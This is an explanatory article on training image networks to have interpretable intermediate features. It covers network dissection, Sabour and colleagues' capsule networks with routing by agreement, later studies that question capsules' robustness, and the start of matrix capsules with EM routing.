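# Capsule networks and interpretable CNNs: training image networks to have interpretable intermediate features

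## What is an interpretable intermediate feature, and what does it mean to build one in?

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, learns from labelled examples to recognise what an image shows. Between the pixels and the final label, it computes several layers of intermediate features, and training determines what each feature responds to. Researchers who want to know why a network labelled a photograph "cat" usually study these features after training. A smaller line of work changes the network or its training to make the features themselves interpretable. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) groups neurons into vectors called capsules, each meant to represent an object or a part of one. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) keeps the ordinary CNN and adds a training penalty that pushes individual feature detectors to respond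 to one object part each. Both designs date from the period when CNNs dominated computer vision, roughly 2012 to 2020 according to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). Since 2021, a different architecture, the transformer, has taken over.

### From pixels to feature maps

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A filter is a much smaller block of learned weights, 5 × 5 × 3 in Li and colleagues' worked example. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the corresponding number in the patch, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is the filter's activation at that position, and it is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A filter five pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a row of 32, so repeating the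 calculation at every position gives a 28 × 28 grid of activations, called the filter's feature map.

Six filters produce six feature maps, which are stacked into a 28 × 28 × 6 block. A function called ReLU sets the block's negative values to zero, and the next layer's filters then slide over the block instead of the pixels. A second-layer filter therefore detects arrangements of first-layer activations. First-layer filters tend to learn to detect colour contrasts and edges at various angles, while deeper filters respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The final layers turn the last feature maps into one score per category.

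Many CNNs also contain pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block of positions. The layers above can then detect that a cat's ear appeared somewhere in the block, but not exactly where. Sabour and colleagues designed capsules partly to avoid losing this positional information.

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. It grows from layer to layer, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width in a network with a single path from input to output:

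$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions it moves at each step. For a 5-wide convolution with stride 1, followed by a 2-wide pooling layer with stride 2 and another 5-wide convolution, the formula gives 1 + 4 + 1 + 8 = 14, so each activation at the top depends on a window 14 pixels wide. A few more such layers make the window large enough to contain a whole cat's head. The formula gives an upper limit, because not every pixel in the window has much influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that influence follows a bell-shaped distribution and that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical window.

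Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. An ordinary classification loss depends only on the final scores, so it doesn't measure whether a person could interpret the layers in between, and some filters are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a high-layer filter that fires for both the head and the legs of a cat, so a bright spot in its feature map could mean either part. If another filter fires only for the head, a bright spot in its map means there is a head at that location.

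The head-and-legs filter is an entangled feature, and real networks contain filters like it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron (in a convolutional layer, the output of one filter) in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that the three don't share some subtle visual property, because images generated to excite the neuron contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons also make the connections between layers hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships between their meanings. Olah and colleagues suspect that entanglement arises because networks spread features over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than there are neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron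 polysemanticity* lists several other studies that found vision neurons responding to unrelated concepts.

### Four properties under one word

Researchers may call a feature interpretable because it has one meaning, because it matches a human concept, because it is separate from other features, or because the network's decision depends on it. A feature can have some of these properties without the others.

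A feature has one meaning when everything that strongly activates it is the same kind of thing. The head-only filter has one meaning by this definition, unlike the filter that responds to both heads and legs.

A feature can have one consistent meaning without matching a human concept, so requiring such a match is a further demand. Olah and colleagues found a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond where fine detail lies on one side and smooth texture on the other, apparently as a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. These neurons confused them at first. Each neuron behaves consistently and so has one meaning, but nobody had a word for it until the researchers coined "high-low frequency detector". Similarly, a filter might fire reliably for the strip of fur between a cat's ear and its eye, which has no everyday name.

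Separateness concerns the whole set of features. Even if one filter responds only to heads, the information about heads is spread across the layer if thirty other filters also fire for heads among other things. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) call a representation disentangled when its individual variables line up with a meaningful division of the problem. To test how special that alignment is, they took the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and influential CNN, after training it to classify photographs of places. They rotated the representation at random, so that each new feature was a weighted mixture of all the original ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched a single feature fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Rotation discards no information, and the later layers can reverse it exactly, so the rotated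 network gives the same answers as before. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that single features are readable. The experiment also counts against earlier claims that individual units were no more meaningful than random combinations of them. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reaches the same conclusion.

The remaining property is that the decision depends on the feature. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a CNN that predicts face attributes, including whether a person is wearing lipstick. Masking the mouth or pasting in a different one hardly changed the lipstick score, because the network relied on other facial features that tend to appear with lipstick in the training photographs. A mouth filter in such a network could have a single, nameable meaning and still explain very little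 about the lipstick prediction.

The direct test is to remove a feature and see how the output changes. Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023), in *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, do this with capsule networks. They require a feature to be both relevant to the data and critical to performance, and they measure how much performance drops when they remove units. For the cat, one would set the head filter's map to zero and watch the "cat" score. If the score barely moves, the network's output may not depend on heads, or other filters may be supplying the same information, in which case the missing property is separateness.

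### Post-hoc analysis

Post-hoc analysis examines or explains a network after training, without changing how it was trained. Most interpretability methods are post-hoc, including filter visualization, heat maps and network dissection. These three concern different properties.

Filter visualization produces a picture of what a filter responds to. In the most common version, a program calculates how each pixel of an input image affects the filter's activation, changes the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. Olah and colleagues count the result as causal evidence because everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. They pair it with photographs from the dataset that activate the same neuron, which can reveal a second kind of trigger that the generated picture missed. For the head-and-legs filter, the photographs would include some that show only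 the legs. Other researchers train a second network to convert feature maps back into images, but Zhang and Zhu point out that this does not mathematically guarantee that the images reflect what the CNN represents.

A heat map explains a single prediction. Some methods trace gradients from the output back to the image, and others search for the regions to which the output is most sensitive. On a photograph of a cat, the map might highlight the head. This suggests what the decision depends on, but it doesn't show which filters carried the information or whether they also fire for legs in other photographs. Zhang and colleagues object that someone has to inspect the highlighted regions image by image, and that the explanation is in terms of pixels, while a person would want object parts.

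Network dissection is the method of Bau and colleagues, and it puts a number on the match between a filter and a concept. It needs images in which people have already marked where each concept appears. For this purpose they assembled Broden, a dataset that combines several collections and covers objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, mostly with labels for individual pixels. The procedure for one filter runs as follows:

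1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the filter's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and keep the area above the threshold. This is the filter's active region.
4. For each concept, add up over the images the area where the active region and the labelled region overlap, and divide by the total area that either of them covers.

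The result is an intersection-over-union score, which is 1 when the two regions coincide everywhere and 0 when they never overlap. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04, and summarise a layer by the number of different concepts its filters detect.

That threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share just under 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable, so the method is more reliable for comparing networks than for judging a particular filter. It also measures whether a filter matches a concept much more directly than whether the filter has only one meaning. Suppose the head-and-legs filter's active region is as large as the labelled heads and falls half on heads and half on legs. Its score for "head" is then 0.5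 divided by 1.5, or about 0.33, which is eight times the threshold. One filter can pass for several concepts, but the published counts use only the top-scoring label, so a mixed filter can be counted as a head detector. In the opposite error, a filter responds consistently to one thing but scores badly because Broden does not label that thing.

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. Raters saw 15 images per filter with the active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those patches. Among the filters in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden has few concepts for low-level patterns.

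The same measurements showed that readability varies with how a network is built and trained. Deeper architectures had more concept detectors than AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, appeared to reduce the number of detectors significantly, even though accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). These differences were side effects of choices engineers made for other reasons.

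### Building interpretability in

Built-in interpretability is interpretability that a designer tries to produce during training, through the architecture or the training loss. Some authors call this "interpretable by design". The term describes the designer's approach and doesn't guarantee that the trained network will be interpretable, so post-hoc methods are still needed to check it. Olah and colleagues mention the idea as a possible way to deal with entangled neurons, by training networks that do not develop them. In their 2018 survey of the field, Zhang and Zhu put capsule networks and interpretable CNNs in this category, separate from methods for understanding pre-trained networks, and found only a few published studies in it.

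A designer has two levers. An architectural constraint changes what the network can compute, or the form in which it can hold the result. A loss leaves the range of possible networks alone and changes which of them training favours. In its simplest form the designer replaces the task loss with a sum,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{extra}}$$

where $L_{\text{extra}}$ is low when the features have the desired form and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts against accuracy. The rotation experiment shows what such a term can add. AlexNet and its rotated twin give identical outputs for every image, so the task loss cannot tell them apart, while a term that depends on individual features can.

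Capsule networks build in interpretable features mainly through their architecture. An ordinary filter outputs one number at each position, which can indicate little more than how strongly a pattern is present. A capsule outputs a vector whose length represents the probability that an entity is present and whose direction represents the entity's pose, such as its position, size and orientation. A capsule for a cat's head could in principle represent both the head's presence and its tilt. Instead of max-pooling, Sabour and colleagues use routing by agreement, which sends each capsule's output mostly to the higher-level capsules whose output it predicts well.

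Using vectors does not by itself force the network to store pose in them, so Sabour and colleagues also added a reconstruction loss when training on handwritten digits. A second network redraws the image from the 16 numbers in the correct digit's capsule, so training favors capsules that retain details such as slant and stroke thickness. The loss does not require each number to have one meaning, and some numbers represented combinations of variations.

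The interpretable CNN relies mainly on a filter loss, which Zhang and colleagues add to each filter in the chosen high layers while keeping the classification loss unchanged. The filter loss rewards a filter for responding to one region of one object category, so the method aims to give each filter a single meaning. Because the method uses no part labels, whether that meaning matches a human concept is left partly to chance, and a filter may learn to respond to a region that has no name.

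The network's architecture also includes a masking step. When the network processes an image, it finds the strongest activation in each of these filters' feature maps and removes activations far from that point. If a filter fires strongly at the cat's head and more weakly at its legs, only the activation at the head reaches the next layer. But the mask acts on each image separately, so by itself it doesn't stop the filter from peaking on a leg in the next photograph.

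## How does a capsule network represent parts and wholes?

A computer graphics program stores an object as a hierarchy of parts. To draw a face, it starts with the pose of the whole face, uses a fixed matrix for each part to calculate where the nose and mouth go, and then fills in the pixels. Capsule networks come from the idea that recognition could run this process in reverse, from pixels to the poses of parts and then to the pose of the whole. In *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously*, a lecture at the University of Toronto, Hinton (2013) concluded that the higher layers of a vision system should look like the representations graphics programs use.

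### Recognising a whole from the poses of its parts

Suppose the centre of an upright face lies 8 pixels above the mouth and 2 pixels above the tip of the nose. A mouth at height 10 then predicts a face centred at height 18, and a nose at height 16 predicts the same. This agreement is evidence for a face. If the whole face moves up by 5 pixels, both predictions move to 23 and still agree. But if the mouth is at height 10 and the nose is below it, at height 4, the predictions are 18 and 6, which don't match. This check should prevent what the survey *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) calls the "Picasso problem", in which an ordinary network may label a picture as a face because it contains eyes, a nose and a mouth, even when they are in the wrong places.

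A full pose also includes size and orientation. When the face tilts, the nose is no longer directly above the mouth, so adding a fixed number of pixels gives the wrong centre. Matrix multiplication gives the right one. Let $T_A$ be the pose of the mouth and $T_B$ the pose of the nose, and let $T_{AC}$ and $T_{BC}$ be the fixed matrices that relate each part to the face. The test for a face is then

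$$T_A T_{AC} \approx T_B T_{BC}$$

and the average of the two products gives the pose of the face. The fixed matrices are the same from every viewpoint, so a network can learn them once and keep them as weights. The poses change with the viewpoint, so they belong in the activations.

An activation is invariant to a change in the image if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes by a corresponding amount. Pooling makes activations roughly invariant to small shifts. Hinton considered invariance the wrong goal, because telling people apart requires knowing the precise spatial relationship between features such as the nose and the mouth. He also argued that CNNs could not extrapolate to very different viewpoints, and expected these two faults to doom them. CNNs later lost their dominance to transformers, not to capsule networks.

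Sabour and colleagues argued that a CNN handles translation by applying the same filter everywhere, but needs either more copies of each filter or more training images to handle other changes of viewpoint. Affine transformations of a flat image combine translation, rotation, scaling and shearing. They have six dimensions, two of which are translation. Covering ten settings for each of the other four would take 10,000 copies of every filter, whereas a capsule network can in principle use one matrix to relate a part to a whole at any rotation or size.

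### Transforming auto-encoders

All of this depends on a first layer that converts pixels into poses. In his lecture, Hinton presented this as a big problem, since nobody has labelled images with the poses of their parts. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang had built the first capsules to solve it in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011). An auto-encoder is a network that learns to redraw its input from a compact internal description. The transforming version has to draw the input as it would look after a known change, such as a shift of two pixels to the right.

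In the simplest version, each capsule's recognition units calculate the probability $p$ that the capsule's entity is present in the image, and the entity's coordinates $x$ and $y$. The network adds the known shift to the coordinates. The capsule's generation units then use the new coordinates to draw a contribution to the output image, and the network multiplies that contribution by $p$, so a capsule whose entity is absent adds nothing. Training reduces the difference between the sum of the contributions and the correctly shifted image.

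This arrangement forces $x$ and $y$ to track a position. The drawing step gets the shift only as an amount added to $x$ and $y$, so its output can be right only if these numbers shift as the image does. The experimenters do not need to know what the entity is or where it is.

Hinton and colleagues trained 30 capsules on handwritten digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction. They compared a capsule's $x$ output for each digit with its output after a three-pixel shift. The output changed by the right amount, except when the digit was already near the limit of the positions the capsule could represent. In another experiment, each capsule produced nine numbers, which the network treated as a 3 × 3 matrix, and the capsules learned to handle rotation, scaling and shearing as well. A larger network with 900 capsules, trained on pairs of stereo images of cars, could also redraw car models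 from outside the training set at a new viewpoint.

The known transformation gives the numbers their meaning. Hinton and colleagues note that the same technique could make a capsule represent any property that an experimenter can change by a known amount. For instance, scaling the brightness of the training images would produce a number for brightness. But training needs pairs of images and an exact description of how they differ.

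A single capsule also cannot represent two copies of its entity at once, because its $x$ and $y$ are linked only by coming from the same capsule. Hinton and colleagues called this a serious weakness and suggested restricting each of the lowest capsules to a small range of poses, so that two copies would seldom fall within the same range. Their experiments trained only this lowest level, so recognizing wholes from agreeing parts was still a proposal.

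### The layers of the 2017 network

Sabour and colleagues added the upper level and turned the design into a classifier, usually called CapsNet. It recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels and greyscale. They trained it on single labelled images instead of the pairs of images with known transformations.

| Layer | What it computes | Output | Learned weights |
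|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 256 filters, 9 × 9, stride 1, with ReLU | 20 × 20 × 256 activations | about 21,000 |
| Primary capsules | 256 filters, 9 × 9, stride 2, in groups of eight | 32 × 6 × 6 capsules of 8 numbers | about 5.3 million |
| Digit capsules | votes and routing | 10 capsules of 16 numbers | about 1.5 million |

The 32 × 6 × 6 arrangement gives 1,152 primary capsules. Each consists of the activations of eight filters at the same position, so the lower half of the network is close to an ordinary CNN. The convolution that produces these capsules contains more than three quarters of the weights.

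Each primary capsule also depends on a large part of the image. It comes after two 9-by-9 convolutions, the first with stride 1, so its window is 1 + 8 + 8 = 17 pixels on each side. MNIST digits fit in a 20-by-20 box, so a primary capsule could respond to most of a digit, and the layer sizes don't guarantee that it will respond to something as small as a single stroke.

The two capsule layers represent position differently. Primary capsules are arranged at 36 positions, so which capsule is active indicates roughly where something is. Sabour and colleagues call this place-coding. A digit capsule receives input from the whole image, so any information about position has to be in its 16 numbers, which they call rate-coding. They expected networks with more layers to shift gradually from place-coding to rate-coding.

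Both capsule layers use the same squashing function. If $s_j$ is the total input to capsule $j$, its output is

$$v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

The first fraction sets the length of the output to a value between 0 and 1, so the length can serve as a probability that the entity is present. The second fraction keeps the direction of the input. An input of length 0.1 produces an output of length 0.01, while inputs of length 1 and 3 produce outputs of length 0.5 and 0.9.

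Each primary capsule then casts a vote for every digit capsule. If $u_i$ is the output of primary capsule $i$, its vote for digit capsule $j$ is

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i$$

where $W_{ij}$ is a learned matrix that turns 8 numbers into 16. It has the role of the fixed matrix that relates a nose to a face, and there is a separate one for each of the 11,520 pairs of capsules. A primary capsule with a short output casts short votes, so weak evidence for a part has little effect on the layer above.

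The analogy with graphics is loose here, because the numbers in a graphics program's pose matrix have a defined geometric meaning, whereas training can set the values in $u_i$ and $W_{ij}$ to anything that reduces the loss. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues likewise observe that capsule designs in general do not constrain the learned poses to interpretable geometric forms.

### Routing by agreement

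The network has to decide how much of each primary capsule's output goes to each digit capsule. It keeps a number $b_{ij}$, called a logit, for every pair and sets all the logits to zero at the start of each image. It then repeats a short cycle, beginning with a softmax, which turns the logits of one primary capsule into coupling coefficients:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

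The coefficients of each primary capsule sum to 1, so the digit capsules compete for its output. With ten digits and all logits at zero, each coefficient starts at 0.1. The total input to a digit capsule is the sum of the votes, weighted by their coupling coefficients,

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\hat{u}_{j|i}$$

and squashing this sum gives the output $v_j$. Finally, Sabour and colleagues update each logit by the scalar product of the vote and the output:

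$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

The scalar product is large when the vote and the output are long and point in the same direction, so a vote that agrees with the digit capsule's output gets a larger coupling coefficient in the next cycle. The network recalculates these coefficients for every image, but the weights $W_{ij}$ stay fixed during the cycles and change only through training.

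For example, suppose two lower capsules each cast a two-dimensional vote for each of two possible parents, A and B. Both vote (1, 0) for A. For B, one votes (0, 1) and the other votes (0, −1).

In the first cycle, each coefficient is 0.5. A's total input is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1, 0), which has length 1, and squashing shortens it to (0.5, 0). B's votes cancel, so its input and output are zero. The scalar product of each vote with the capsule's output is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the logits for A rise to 0.5 and those for B stay at 0. The softmax then gives A a coefficient of $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+1)$, or 0.62, for the next cycle.

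| Cycle | Coupling to A | Coupling to B | Length of A's input | Length of A's output | Length of B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

Agreement raises the coupling to A, which lengthens A's output and so increases the agreement measured in the next cycle. If the cycles continued indefinitely, the coupling would approach 1 and the length of A's output would approach 0.8.

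After three cycles, though, each lower capsule still sends a quarter of its output to an absent parent. With ten parents, the output can be split even more evenly. If all the votes have length 1 and only one parent receives any agreement, the two updates before the third cycle can raise that parent's coefficient from 0.10 to at most 0.45. Trained votes can be longer than 1, which sharpens the couplings, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that a part ends up with a single parent. If both lower capsules in the example had also voted (1, 0) for B, the couplings would have stayed at 0.50 however many cycles were run.

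The scalar product also barely distinguishes good agreement from very good agreement. For vectors of a given length, it depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.985 at 10 degrees and 0.996 at 5 degrees. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues count this among the faults of the 2017 design, and Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, replaced the procedure with one that fits clusters to the votes. Chance agreement is less of a concern. The cosine between two random directions in 16 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so several unrelated votes are unlikely to line up.

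Sabour and colleagues recommended three cycles for all their experiments, because networks with more cycles tended to overfit their training images. As experimental evidence of convergence, they reported that after long training on MNIST, the average logit changed by 0.007 in the second cycle and by about 0.00001 in the fifth. A change of 0.007 alters a coupling coefficient by less than 1% of its value, although an average over thousands of pairs can hide a few large changes. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) later gave an objective function that the procedure minimises and proved that the procedure converges.

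### What the network learns from

The label of each image enters training through the margin loss. For digit $k$ it is

$$L_k = T_k\max(0,\,0.9-\|v_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\,\|v_k\|-0.1)^2$$

where $T_k$ is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 otherwise. The capsule for a digit that is present incurs a penalty if its output is shorter than 0.9, and the capsule for an absent digit incurs one if its output is longer than 0.1. The weight of 0.5 stops the nine absent digits from shrinking all the outputs early in training. If A in the worked example were the correct digit, the loss would fall from 0.16 with the output of the first cycle to 0.04 with that of the third.

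The total loss is the sum of the ten digits' losses. Because each digit has its own term, the network can detect two digits in one image, which an ordinary softmax over the classes would discourage. The length is only loosely a "probability", because the loss is zero for any present digit with a length above 0.9 and any absent digit with a length below 0.1, and it was not designed to make a length of 0.7 correspond to a 70% chance.

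A decoder with three ordinary layers redraws the digit for the reconstruction loss. Before it runs, Sabour and colleagues set the outputs of the nine incorrect digit capsules to zero. They multiply the sum of the squared differences between the original and redrawn pixels by 0.0005 to keep reconstruction from dominating the margin loss. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this is equivalent to multiplying the average squared error per pixel by about 0.39.

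### How well it worked in 2017

Sabour and colleagues compared CapsNet with CNNs on MNIST digits and on MultiMNIST, in which one digit lies over another. The boxes around the two digits overlapped by 80% on average, and the network had to identify both. A single routing cycle leaves all the couplings equal, so the rows with one cycle show how the network performed without routing by agreement.

| Network | Routing cycles | Reconstruction loss | MNIST error | MultiMNIST error |
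|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN baseline | none | no | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| CapsNet | 1 | no | 0.34% | not reported |
| CapsNet | 1 | yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| CapsNet | 3 | no | 0.35% | not reported |
| CapsNet | 3 | yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

On MNIST, the best CapsNet misclassified about 14 fewer of the 10,000 test images than the baseline. It had 8.2 million parameters, against 35.4 million for the baseline. Without the reconstruction loss, routing made no measurable difference, since the error rates of 0.34% and 0.35% are well within the variation between training runs. On MultiMNIST, most of the improvement over the CNN came with the additional routing cycles.

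The overlapping digits also gave some evidence that the network separated one object from another. When Sabour and colleagues decoded the two longest digit capsules one at a time, they got two separate digits, and pixels where the strokes crossed could appear in both. They also decoded the capsules for digits that were absent. For an image of a 5 and a 0, decoding the 7 capsule did not produce a convincing 7, which suggests that this capsule had not collected strokes from the 5 or the 0.

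"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" tested how well a capsule network (CapsNet) and a CNN handle changes in viewpoint. Both were trained on MNIST digits placed at random positions on a larger background, then tested on affNIST, which contains digits with small affine transformations. Training stopped when the networks had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary digits, 99.23% for CapsNet and 99.22% for the CNN. On affNIST, CapsNet got 79% right and the CNN 66%. This seemed to confirm the argument about viewpoints and part-whole matrices.

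Later studies explained the advantage differently. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, raised a modified capsule network's affNIST accuracy to 93.21% without routing. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, then showed that the original CNN had been a weak baseline. They kept CapsNet's two convolutions and replaced everything above them with global average pooling, which averages each feature map, and a simple output layer. This network reached 94.11%. On overlapping digits, their CNN with larger filters reached 97.11% accuracy, compared with 95.18% for CapsNet.

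Removing routing from the capsule network lowered accuracy on overlapping digits from 93.26% to 90.07%, so routing helped in their experiments too. They attributed the benefit to the greater capacity of a network that can weight its votes. Because ordinary CNNs could match or exceed the 2017 accuracy figures, those figures are poor evidence that the capsule network had found parts and assembled them into wholes.

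Results on other images were mixed from the start. On smallNORB, a set of stereo images of toys, CapsNet had an error of 2.7%, about equal to the best published result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a combination of seven networks had an error of 10.6%, roughly the same as the first CNNs applied to that dataset. Sabour and colleagues attributed this to the photographs' varied backgrounds. A capsule network works best when its capsules can account for everything in the image, and these backgrounds varied too much for a network of reasonable size to model. Adding a "none of the above" option to the routing softmax helped only partly.

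### Reading a trained capsule network

The length of a capsule's vector should show whether an entity is present, and the direction should give its pose. A reader can also inspect the coupling coefficients, which should link the active capsules into a parse tree. Each active capsule is a node in this tree, and a strong coupling connects a part to the whole it belongs to. Sabour and colleagues described the tree for a particular image as carved out of the fixed network, like a sculpture from a block of stone.

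Training gives the most direct support to interpreting a capsule's length as presence, at least in the top layer, where the margin loss compares the length of every digit capsule with the label. But these lengths add little to what a person can already read from an ordinary CNN, whose class scores also indicate which digit is present. The squashing function keeps the lengths of the primary capsules below 1, and interpreting those lengths as the presence of parts is an assumption.

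To examine what the direction represents, Sabour and colleagues changed one of the 16 numbers in the correct digit capsule from −0.25 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05, and had the decoder draw the result at each step. One dimension almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled stroke thickness or skew, and some affected only one region of the digit. For a 6, separate dimensions changed the length of the upper stroke and the size of the loop. Several dimensions combined properties, such as scale with thickness or width with translation.

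These pictures are good evidence that the capsule contains information about style and shape, some of it along single dimensions, but weaker evidence about how the network classifies. The class score depends only on the length of the digit capsule's vector, so rotating the vector without changing its length would alter the drawing but not the score. In terms of the four properties of interpretable features, the width dimension may have one nameable meaning even though the final decision does not depend on it.

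The losses also don't favor giving each property its own dimension, for the same reason that the task loss was identical for AlexNet and its rotated copy. Rotating the 16-dimensional space of one digit capsule, along with all the votes for it, leaves every length and scalar product unchanged, and the decoder's first layer can reverse the rotation. Some other aspect of training must cause a width dimension to appear so regularly.

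To find which components were responsible, Gu and colleagues added parts of CapsNet to an ordinary CNN. When the decoder received all 160 numbers from the ten classes, changing one number hardly affected the drawing. When it received only the 16 numbers of the correct class, changing one number had a visible effect, and the squashing function made the effect stronger. They also measured compactness, which is higher when a change such as rotating the digit affects fewer dimensions. The CNN with the restricted decoder input and squashing, but no routing, scored 0.0325 for rotation and 0.2010 for horizontal shifts. The full CapsNet scored 0.0031 and 0.0107. By this measure, routing made the dimensions harder to interpret, although Sabour and colleagues had introduced it to relate parts to wholes.

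The parse tree was shallow because Sabour and colleagues used routing only between the primary capsules and the digit capsules. They did not use it below the primary capsules because the first convolution produces single numbers, which have no direction to agree on. The tree therefore has 1,152 possible parts directly beneath ten possible wholes, with no level in between where strokes could combine into a loop before the loop becomes part of a 6. The couplings could still show which primary capsules contributed to which digit, but *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) disputes the assumption that such networks form a parse tree for each image.

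The primary capsules are the network's candidates for object parts, but neither loss constrains them directly. The margin loss depends on the lengths of the digit capsules, and the reconstruction loss depends on an image decoded from one of them. In the transforming auto-encoder, the known shift fixed the meaning of $x$ and $y$, but a primary capsule in CapsNet can hold any eight numbers that help make the correct digit capsule long and help the decoder redraw the image. The perturbation test changed only the digit capsules, so it did not show whether the primary capsules represented strokes, corners or anything else a person could name.

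## How have later capsule designs tried to make the features clearer?

Later designers tried in several ways to constrain what capsules represent. In 2018, Hinton and his co-authors gave each capsule separate outputs for presence and pose. Other designs train the lowest capsules to draw or move visible parts, or use labels to assign each capsule a meaning in advance. In 2021, Hinton proposed abandoning routing. Most of these projects measured classification accuracy, but only a few compared the learned features with parts or attributes that people had marked.

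### Separating presence from pose

CapsNet needs its squashing function so that a vector's length can stand for presence, and Hinton and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on matrix capsules, called that function unprincipled. Their new capsule has two separate outputs. An activation between 0 and 1 gives the probability that the entity is present, and a 4 × 4 matrix gives its pose. If $M_i$ is the pose of lower capsule $i$, its vote for higher capsule $j$ is

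$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$$

The learned matrix $W_{ij}$ is also 4 × 4, so each pair of capsules needs 16 weights, instead of the 256 it would need if poses were written as vectors of 16 numbers.

Routing now means finding clusters of similar votes. The network uses expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure for fitting bell-shaped clusters to data. As in CapsNet, the couplings start out equal. Each cycle then has three steps:

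1. For each higher capsule, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the incoming votes, separately for each of the 16 numbers. A vote has more weight if its coupling coefficient is large and the lower capsule is active. The mean becomes the higher capsule's pose.
2. Calculate the higher capsule's activation from the spread of the votes.
3. Recalculate the coupling coefficients, so that each lower capsule sends more of its output to active capsules whose clusters fit its vote.

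The formula in step 2 is

$$a_j = \text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\Big(\beta_a - R_j\sum_{h=1}^{16}(\beta_u + \ln \sigma_j^h)\Big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma_j^h$ is the standard deviation of the votes in dimension $h$ and $R_j$ is their total weight. Training sets $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$, while $\lambda$ rises from cycle to cycle on a fixed schedule. The logistic function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A tight cluster has a small $\sigma$ and therefore a low logarithm, which raises the activation.

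The face's mouth and nose each predict the height of its centre. In an intact face, the predictions might be 18 and 18.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the nose is below the mouth, they might be 18 and 6, with a standard deviation of 6. The logarithms of these deviations are −2.3 and 1.8, so with two full votes this dimension alone gives the intact face an advantage of about 8.2 inside the brackets. Halving the spread always adds the same amount, however tight the cluster already is, which corrects the insensitivity of CapsNet's scalar product.

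The network also has more levels than CapsNet. It routes from the primary capsules through two further capsule layers to the class capsules, so it could represent a part made of smaller parts. Before the last routing step, it adds each lower capsule's position in the image to two entries of its vote matrix. Hinton and colleagues expected this to make those two entries represent fine position, but they did not assign a meaning to the other entries.

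They tested the design on smallNORB, a dataset of images of toys from five categories, photographed from 18 angles around the toy and nine elevations, under six lighting conditions. The toys are all painted the same green, so the network has to rely on shape.

| Version of the network | Test error on smallNORB |
|---|---|
| Three routing cycles, matrix poses | 1.8% |
| One routing cycle | 9.7% |
| Two routing cycles | 2.2% |
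| Five routing cycles | 3.9% |
| Vector poses instead of matrices | 2.9% |
| No positions added to the votes | 2.6% |
| Activations in a layer forced to sum to 1 | 4.5% |

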